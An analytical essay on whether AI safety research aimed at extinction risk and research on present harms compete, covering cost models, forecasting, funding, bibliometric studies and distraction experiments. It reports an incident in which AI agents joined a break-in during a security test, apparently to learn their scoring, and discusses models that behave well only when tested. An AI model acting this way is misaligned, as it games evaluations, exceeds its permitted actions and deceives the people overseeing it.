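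The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI separately. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American policymakers commonly assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In simplified form, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is

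effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

Jones suggests cautious values for each. Spending 1% more lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01% of its current value, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. The risk is 1%, and an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. In the full model, where money can remove up to half of the 1% risk, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income every year for a decade.

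Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of national income, again with no value placed on future generations, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. With the main assumptions, the first dollar of safety spending buys roughly $3 worth of protection. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same dollar buys about 30 cents' worth, so it isn't worth spending.

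Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may well be true, but the model can't establish it. Jones had no data on how much risk a dollar of research removes and let the figure vary over a wide range, so the 8.1% is an average over assumptions. Both calculations do show that someone who cares only about people now alive can have good reason to spend heavily on preventing catastrophes, provided that the risk is not tiny and that spending reduces it.

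### Can anyone know the probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no one can estimate the risk of extinction by AI well enough to guide a government. They consider three ways of arriving at a probability. An insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers AI and the people who govern it. The third way is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

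Those judgements vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them put it at 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero.

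A good forecasting track record wouldn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1%, and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet with a standard scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell confidently from their scores which was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field and to take up forecasting.

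They conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. Research that reduces present harms easily meets this standard. But a risk that nobody can estimate is not necessarily low, and a policy that is sensible if the risk is negligible may be reckless if it is 5%. Their objection is strongest against expensive measures that governments impose on unwilling people, since those people are entitled to an explanation. It is much weaker against a foundation that spends its own money on research, and they accept that forecasts may be useful for private decisions.

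The problem remains even under lower forecasts. The forum post applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.73% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050. It estimates that cutting that chance by a hundredth, to about 0.72%, would be worth up to about $8 billion to the United States. The post warns that its workings are unchecked, and the figure is useful only if some affordable programme could achieve such a reduction.

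### Two projects for $100 million

A hypothetical comparison can show how much the choice depends on the probability. A foundation can fund one of two $100 million projects. The first would reduce a present harm that costs people $50 billion a year by 0.5% for five years. That would prevent $250 million of damage a year, or $1.25 billion in total.

The second project tries to prevent a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. If each life is valued at $1 million, a modest figure by American standards, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is 1% and the project reduces it by a thousandth, to 0.999%. The benefit is then $8,000 trillion × 0.01 × 0.001, or $80 billion.

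| Chance of the catastrophe | Benefit of the present-harm project | Benefit of the catastrophe project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.25 billion | $80 billion |
| 0.1% | $1.25 billion | $8 billion |
| 0.01% | $1.25 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 0% | $1.25 billion | Nothing |

At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe project does 64 times as much good as the present-harm project, but at 0.01% the present-harm project does more. The present-harm project returns over twelve times its cost in every row because its benefit doesn't depend on the catastrophe.

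A project can therefore be worth funding without being the one to fund first. A town that can afford only one road project may be right to build a bypass, even if a bridge would also have repaid its cost. Choosing the bypass doesn't show that the bridge isn't worth building. In the same way, the first project can satisfy the worth premise against ordinary alternatives and still rank below the second, though a funder who can afford both should fund both.

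The comparison appears to count against the strong conclusion, because the catastrophe project comes first if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about one in 6.4 million. If the project removes a thousandth of the risk, even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is far above the level at which the order flips. However, nobody can measure that fraction. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% but the project removes only a hundred-thousandth of it, the benefit is again $0.8 billion and the present harm comes first.

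The second project might also make the catastrophe more likely, for example by speeding up AI development, as training on human feedback may have done. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by a thousandth and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its average benefit then falls from $80 billion to $16 billion, and at even odds it falls to zero. This is the best argument for the strong conclusion, since it applies even if the risk is high. But it has to be made separately for each project, because research on present harms can backfire too.

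### When the dates move closer

Ord's 10% estimate for AI is the product of a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Someone who becomes almost certain that AGI will arrive by then, but keeps the 20% figure, should raise the estimate to nearly 20%.

Some prominent developers now expect AGI very soon. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). They may be wrong, and the LEAP panel expected AGI much later.

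Prevention becomes more urgent, but not easier, when the danger is closer. When Jones shortens the time before the danger from ten years to five, the best yearly spending rises slightly, from 15.8% of national income to 16.9%. The risk that remains after that spending also rises, from 0.67% to 0.78%, because there are fewer years in which to spend.

Early AGI could also reduce the value of the present-harm project. If AGI made today's systems obsolete after two years, the project would prevent $0.5 billion of damage instead of $1.25 billion. That is still five times its cost, but the drop would widen the gap with the catastrophe project, whose value early AGI would increase.

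The danger from autonomous systems is also less hypothetical than it was. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in a break-in at another company during a security test. An incident like this gives researchers real misconduct to study, so work on loss of control can get some of the feedback it used to lack, though the incident doesn't show how likely extinction is.

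### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms may lead to catastrophe rather than being a separate problem. On the usual "decisive" view, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. On the "accumulative" view, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

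Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate. Governments are too busy with problems at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

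Suppose the world has a 10% chance of such a blackout, and that a healthy society would fail to recover from one blackout in 1,000, but a weakened society from one in 100. Years of smaller harms would then raise the chance of permanent collapse from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the present-harm project prevented 0.5% of that rise, and collapse counted as badly as the loss of 8 billion lives, this would add $36 billion to the project's value. The same project would reduce both a present harm and a catastrophic risk. The argument doesn't depend on AGI, since ordinary AI systems could weaken society this way on their own.

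This $36 billion comes from invented probabilities, and the real ones are no easier to estimate than the chance of an AI takeover. Loi and colleagues face this difficulty when they suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could prevent countries from cooperating, which could leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this path about as plausible as collapse through misalignment. They may be right, but someone who rejects speculative probabilities as a reason to work on superintelligence can't consistently use them as a reason to work on human rights.

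Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, so a crisis can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. Covid is an awkward example, since the world recovered from it. The harms measured so far also look too small to add up to an existential catastrophe. Accumulative risk is a good reason to keep watching whether such harms grow and combine, but it doesn't make every present harm existential, and Kasirzadeh accepts that many are not.

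### When a state needs fewer workers

The most developed argument of this kind concerns jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers influence what companies produce by spending their wages, and they pay the taxes that fund the state. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI takes over this work, people could keep the vote but lose much of their leverage over the governments they elect.

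Suppose a government collects $80 of every $100 in tax from workers and $20 from AI companies. If a tenth of the workers strike or leave, the government loses $8, so it has good reason to listen to them. If the shares are reversed, it loses only $2. Kulveit and colleagues compare this second case to states that depend on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

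Redistribution would solve only part of the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people would have enough to live on, but they would rely on a government that no longer needs them. The failure of one protection can also weaken others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would protect the remaining workers. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose influence this way even if no AI system seizes power, and that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent it.

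Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe how one problem makes the next worse, but Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they leave out resistance, a form of feedback that would slow the process down. People form movements, reject technologies and change governments, so history rarely continues along a trend. Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

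This is a fair criticism of the stories as predictions, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise. They argue that AI may weaken the means of resistance, because a strike achieves little against an employer who doesn't need the strikers. Jedlička's examples mostly come from periods when governments and armies still needed many people, so they don't show whether resistance would work as well once that need is gone.

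Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't remove the choice between present harms and possible catastrophes for anyone who sets the chance of AGI to zero, because it depends on AI that outcompetes people at most kinds of work. Today's job losses are nowhere near that scale. But they also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which would make replacement easier when it came. This could start earlier and may be one reason firms are hiring fewer beginners, though the hiring data aren't enough to tell.

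The argument also gives little support to technical alignment research. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hammond and colleagues, say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar progression from widespread use of AI to people being unable to earn enough to live on. Much of the remedy it proposes lies in how society introduces AI and meets people's basic needs, which is work for labour and tax policy, with some help from coordination research.

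Measurement is where researchers concerned about present harms and those concerned about possible catastrophes would come closest to choosing the same project. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much of the economy's output comes from AI and how many important company decisions AI makes. A study that also followed rejected young applicants for ten years would show how much the lack of jobs is harming them now and whether people are permanently losing their place in the economy.

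## Does a researcher's motive change the research?

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano published a short post arguing that AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. Christiano had helped develop training on human feedback and by then worked at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep control of systems far more capable than today's. Companies were using alignment methods to make chatbots very cautious. Christiano feared that people annoyed by these chatbots would come to see alignment as "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it. Someone whose chatbot had refused to write a joke about lawyers, for example, might then oppose research on preventing an AI takeover.

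Casper replied the same month in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*. Casper shared the worry but thought that researchers who fear extinction should put much more emphasis on present uses of AI. The harms of existing AI matter in themselves, just as disease and poverty do. Researchers also learn from working on them. To improve social media feeds, for example, they would have to learn to distinguish what people want from what they seem to want. People who work on present harms could also be allies, but some had told Casper that they felt dismissed.

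Only the first of these reasons would still apply if the chance of AGI were zero. The second also adds a goal that victims of present harm may not share. Casper expected laws against discriminatory software to create a bureaucracy that would slow the release of risky systems. Casper saw that delay as a benefit, but a job applicant waiting for a fairer hiring tool might object to it.

One of Casper's readers argued that researchers worried about extinction would gain influence by keeping their distance from critics of present harms, because the people who build AI regard many of those critics as scolds. A deep learning researcher replied that the field already felt cliquey and dismissive, which put people off joining. Neither had evidence about which effect was larger.

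Christiano agreed that some near-term applications could be top priorities, but wanted to be open about ARC's own purpose. A reviewer who thought ARC was trying to prevent car crashes would judge its work by the wrong standard, and a donor might support it for a reason Christiano considered false.

### Would it help a self-driving car?

The car was their test case. ARC was working on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model gives a normal-looking answer for an unusual internal reason. Casper was surprised that such a tool might be useless for today's models. He argued that any misaligned model has some set of inputs that makes it behave badly, so a method that can find well-hidden faults should find ordinary ones too.

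Christiano replied that ARC had two faults in mind. In one, a model understands the world so differently from people that it reports what a person would say instead of what is true. In the other, a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently once the test is over. Neither is likely in a car. Engineers can check whether there was a pedestrian in the road, so they don't have to rely on the car's report. Another participant added that a car that drives badly is usually unable to drive well, rather than choosing to drive badly.

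If a self-driving car fails to brake for a cyclist in fog, its internal workings may look the same as on any other foggy day, so an anomaly detector may have nothing to flag. More training in fog would probably help more than the detector. Christiano thought that anyone who wanted safer cars should find out which failures matter most and work on those.

The discussion ended with a distinction between strengthening a general method and adapting it to one problem. One example was a technique that compares a model's internal activity on contrasting statements to detect whether it represents them as true. Making the comparison more reliable could help with many kinds of model, including those in cars, while adding assumptions about how models represent truth would help only with models that have some notion of truth.

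A method is therefore likely to carry over if the two systems fail for the same reason. Motive matters because it determines which kind of failure the researcher designs for. But a failure expected only in future systems can become a present one. In 2022, misbehaviour that depends on the model recognising a test was mostly a worry about later systems. Since the break-in by OpenAI's agents, apparently to learn how their test was scored, ARC's second problem has looked much closer to a present harm, although solving it would still do little for the cyclist.

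### Methods that stop working on stronger systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) had already described two kinds of present problem that could become relevant to humanity's survival, though they considered the AI systems of 2020 too limited to threaten it. Solutions to safety problems, such as accidents with self-driving cars, might also work for more powerful systems. Ethical problems, such as unfair or unaccountable software, might grow more dangerous as AI gains influence. For example, a program whose decisions nobody can challenge could do far more damage running a power grid than setting library fines.

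They also warned that a method which works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones can create a false sense of security. Suppose a company has people check every program its coding agent writes, and they catch 95 out of 100 faults. A later agent writes programs too complicated for them, and they catch only 20 out of 100. If the managers still trust the old figure, they may release a program they would have held back if they had no checks.

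A researcher who cares only about present harm has little reason to worry about whether the checks will work on the next agent, because they worked on the first. For a researcher who fears catastrophe, this is the most important thing to find out. Critch and Krueger consider it a research problem in its own right.

ARCHES examines 29 research directions. Its authors expected people to pursue many of them for reasons unrelated to extinction, and they welcomed the overlap. They also noted that researchers tend to explain such work by its everyday applications, because these are more concrete, so the reason given in a paper may not be why someone wrote it.

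Hendrycks and three colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. A later post by Hendrycks and others presented many of the same problems as ways to reduce that risk. The justification changed with the audience much more than the list of problems did.

### Practising on existing models

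In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers who fear catastrophe should practise on the models they already had. GPT-3 had absorbed a vast amount of text about illness, but someone who described their symptoms to it might get the sort of answer that a random internet user would give. Cotra saw this as a small version of a future problem, in which people must get good work out of systems that know more than they do. In simplified form, the exercise works as follows:

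1. Researchers choose a task at which a model could outperform one group of people, such as patients, but not another, such as doctors.
2. The patients supervise the model's training. Researchers may give them tools, such as a second model that helps them to evaluate the answers.
3. The doctors check the results, but have no part in the training.

Suppose patients judge 50% of medical answers correctly, doctors judge 90% correctly, and patients with the new tools judge 80% correctly. The tools have closed three quarters of the gap between patients and doctors. If they keep working as models improve, they might also work when a model knows more than any doctor and nobody can check its answers unaided.

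Two projects can both aim to get good medical advice from the same model but use opposite methods because their motives differ. It would be absurd for a company that wants to give better health advice this year to keep doctors out of the training. One reader pointed out that developers could simply train the model on a collection of expert advice. Cotra, however, agreed with another reader that the training should include no data from experts, because using their knowledge would defeat the purpose of the research.

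Cotra's motive also influenced the choice of problem. Cotra wanted to see more work both on getting models to surpass the people who train them and on stopping models from lying or using racist slurs, but found the second kind somewhat less exciting. Some people thought the second kind was more relevant to preventing catastrophe. Someone concerned with online abuse would probably also rank it first.

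Cotra admitted that the proposal looked close to ordinary product development and that it might not help against a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. If the chance of AGI were zero, the rule against using experts would lose most of its purpose. The tools could still be valuable where experts are scarce or expensive, but researchers would have to compare them with the cheaper option of asking a few doctors.

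### One motive, two answers

A shared motive does not determine which research to do. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, rated established areas by how much they might reduce existential risk, and gave little direct credit to methods that keep AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Critch reasoned that companies release a product when it is reliable enough. If a delivery firm waits until its robots have fewer than one accident in 10,000 trips, better methods let it start sooner, but people on the pavement face the same accident rate.

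Christiano, who fears similar catastrophes, thought that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose the firm launches its robot when its reliability and speed scores add up to 10. Without the research, it would launch at 5 and 5. With the research, reliability reaches 7 while speed is still at 3, so the firm launches a slower, safer robot. Critch answered that reliability dominates such decisions in practice. They disagree about how companies behave, and someone who cared only about this year's accidents would have to settle the same question.

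Fear of extinction also led Critch to some conclusions that campaigners against present harms might welcome. In Critch's view, AI systems that serve only their own users could create political conflict and competitive pressure, so developers should make systems that are transparent and visibly fair to everyone else. Critch praised the European Union's data protection law because it began a process in which governments decide how far companies' systems may reason about people.

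### What three studies of the field found

Individual cases can't show how often different motives lead to different work. Three studies have looked at large numbers of papers, but they relied on topics, vocabulary and co-authors, which are only indirect evidence of motives. None asked the researchers about their motives.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the common impression that AI safety is mainly about extinction. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers that mentioned AI and words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers to find more. After screening nearly 2,800 results, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data, while the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included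 the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

The search terms partly explain this result, since a search for "robust" will find papers on coping with bad data. The review also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the work on existential risk appears. The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research addresses faults in current systems, but weak evidence about what most people in the AI safety community do. It may also miss some of the research closest to present harm, such as a method for reading smudged hospital forms, because it excluded papers useful in only one narrow application.

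To study who works with whom, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, keywords alone wrongly picked out 41% of papers that weren't about safety and 56% of papers that weren't about ethics, so they used a language model to check each remaining paper's title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers. On a sample, the model's decisions closely matched those of human readers.

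However, Roytburg and Miller used keywords to decide which community a paper belonged to. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and counted as mixed, while a paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety. Because "explainability" was a safety keyword, a study of how banks explain refused loans could count as pure safety, even if the researcher cared only about fairness to the customer.

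By this method, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. Some of their other results make the separation look less complete:

- Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed rather than purely safety or purely ethics.
- Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected. With random labels, the figure would have been 21.5%. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, so ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.
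- The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign that the links are fragile. With random labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with a divide.

The communities seem to be separate, but probably less so than the headline figure suggests. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether people read each other's work.

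The third study examined how ethics and safety papers address each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an extended version of their earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it discussed the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combined the two fields' ideas). Scores of 1 and 2 counted as low. The table shows the results for the 3,536 papers whose full text was available.

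| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 | Coexistence: 72 |
| **High engagement** | Confrontation: 32 | Bridging: 59 |

The researchers checked 272 of the scores by hand. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fairly poor. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found them convincing. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the second check was no longer independent of the model.

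A bigger problem is that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. Someone writing about image recognition in bad light has no particular reason to discuss racial justice. The 95.4% is therefore good evidence that few papers discuss the relationship between the fields, but poor evidence of hostility. Open hostility was rare, at about 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers.

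The study is more informative about what each field works on. Only the ethics papers covered methods for involving affected people in design, and they were almost the only ones to cover questions such as how someone can appeal against an automated decision. Most techniques for tracing a model's internal mechanisms appeared only in the safety papers, and self-improving systems appeared almost exclusively there. But both fields studied how to learn what people value, how to explain models' decisions and how to test whether benchmarks measure what they should.

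Methods also move in both directions. The Edinburgh Futures Institute credits research on "responsible AI" with developing audits for unjust or dangerous outputs and with adapting red-teaming from cybersecurity. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Safety researchers now rely heavily on it to look for much larger dangers.

The most striking gap is in research on coordination. Only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group considered whether AI systems that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Pricing programs already raise this problem, and people who fear catastrophe worry about it too. Both motives are therefore reasons to study it, but hardly anyone has done so with both in mind.

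### Who pays for the research

Funders' motives may matter more than researchers', since unfunded projects usually don't happen. In *AI alignment topics*, a guide to what one set of grants would support, Christiano asked for work on problems that pose an existential risk "rather than causing short-term problems". The work also had to advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general. A study of biased hiring tools would fail the first condition even if it helped many people.

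The largest sums now come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has a similar aim. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It wants progress on "the most important and neglected problems in navigating transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

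Other funders are growing too. The November 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview and Macroscopic have at least tripled their giving or soon will, and predicts large donations from the OpenAI Foundation. Apart from that foundation, the big funders had supported AI safety for years, so the recent growth doesn't reflect many new donors with new motives. Manifund, the bulletin's publisher, cautions that the amounts are often best guesses and that some money may be counted twice because funders also give to each other.

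Spending on present harms is harder to add up, probably because much of it goes to ordinary research in computer science, law and economics, but one comparison is possible within Coefficient Giving. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call in which the foundation expected to spend $10–30 million on AI's risks and benefits for health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. That is 1–3% of what it expected to commit to AI safety in the same year. The call supports research, policy and practical programmes, not the development of new AI tools, so it would be wrong to treat it as a small budget for alignment research on present harms.

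A funder's main concern doesn't always determine what it funds. Schmidt Sciences is one of the principal backers of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that received more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Schmidt Sciences also paid for part of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's research on bringing the two fields together. They suspect that funding may be one of the main causes of confrontation between the fields, though they did not study it.

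### Problem, method and test of success

A researcher's motive most predictably affects how they judge success. Two researchers can work on the same problem, and even share much of their code, but disagree about whether the project has worked.

| Project | Success for someone reducing present harm | Success for someone preventing catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's decisions | A rejected applicant can challenge the decision | The explanation exposes a goal that the model conceals |
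| Improving health advice | Patients get better advice | Supervision works even when the model knows more than its supervisors |
| Detecting anomalies | Fewer cars crash | The detector catches a model that behaves well only during tests |

Motive only partly explains which problems researchers choose. It explains why few people who fear extinction study appeals against automated decisions, and why few people who study discrimination work on self-improving systems. But it doesn't explain why Critch and Christiano disagree about reliability, or why researchers in both fields try to learn what people value. Researchers' choices also depend on their beliefs about how companies behave and which methods will generalise.

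Method often depends more on the problem than on the motive. Motive does affect the method when the test of success rules out the easiest solution, as when Cotra's exercise keeps doctors out of the training. A funder concerned with present harms should look for such restrictions, because they make a project slower or more expensive without helping today's patients.

That funder would learn more by asking applicants what result, within a few years, would persuade them that their project had failed. Asking why they care about AI would reveal fairly little, since researchers adapt their explanations to their audience. If an applicant answers that patients would still be getting bad advice, present harms might justify the project. If the project could fail only in a system that nobody has built yet, it needs a different justification, even if it happens to help some patients along the way.

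## Does warning of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. If so, research on catastrophe and warnings about extinction leave less help for people such as job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool. The claim has four versions, and evidence about one has little bearing on the others.

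| Version | What it claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | People who hear about extinction worry less about jobs or bias | Surveys and experiments |
| Lawmakers | Governments work on future systems instead of rules for today's | Records of hearings, summits and laws |
| Money | Funders pay for work on catastrophe instead of work on present harms | Grant records, and some idea of where the money would otherwise have gone |
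| Companies' intentions | Companies talk about extinction in order to avoid rules for the products they sell now | Evidence of motives, such as internal documents |

All four are harder to test than they look. Suppose a newspaper prints 10 articles about AI a month, 9 on present harms and 1 on extinction. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it prints 20 a month, 12 on present harms and 8 on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, but the number of such articles has risen by a third. The 10 extra articles may have replaced coverage of unrelated topics, such as football.

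### From the 2023 letters to the present

The worry that warning of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms is older than ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo as an early example. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books like Bostrom's make an AI takeover easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

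The dispute became heated in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Critics answered within weeks. *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The journal also said that such talk suited technology companies. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called it a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said that putting hypothetical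 harms first shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule catastrophe out.

Most of these critics asserted the effect without measuring it, and many also thought the danger was imaginary. The claim has since gained defenders who take the danger seriously. Mills (2026) reports in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* that the management professor Ethan Mollick said in November that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse. He complained that panic about it leaves no room to discuss anything else, such as policies that encourage firms to support workers with AI instead of replacing them. Albergotti (2026) had argued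 in September, in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss economic and social dangers. Mollick's version doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, so evidence about attention could settle it.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw the public's attention away from present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style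 would be consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate risks lower than the control group did. The table shows how their ratings differed from the control group's.

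| Experiment | Question | Scale | Difference | Statistically significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| May | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| May | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| June | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| June | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| June | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| June | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

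The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The only sign of distraction, the lower impact rating in May, narrowly missed the corrected threshold and did not recur in June, when there were more participants. People who read headlines about existential threats did rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

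In the June experiment, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The paper's title makes a firmer claim than its results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which still allows for a small effect. Their conclusion also rests on ratings, which don't force people to choose between risks as rankings do, since a person can rate every risk eight out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two experiments but did not use them for this conclusion.

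A short survey can't settle what happens to institutions, which have limited time and money. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, only six are left for everything else, even if every member cares about biased hiring as much as before. The survey participants also read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas politicians and editors have heard warnings for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on public agendas, funding and regulators as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

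Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction, used to make the distraction argument. When the experiments came out in 2025, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear about policy had not come true either, because campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but it carries some weight because it goes against his earlier position.

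### Laws, searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who felt closer to the safety community than to its critics looked for real-world evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms.

The evidence about lawmakers was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That is a sensible division of labour for a summit, but the government might have given the same explanation if warnings of catastrophe had distracted it from present harms.

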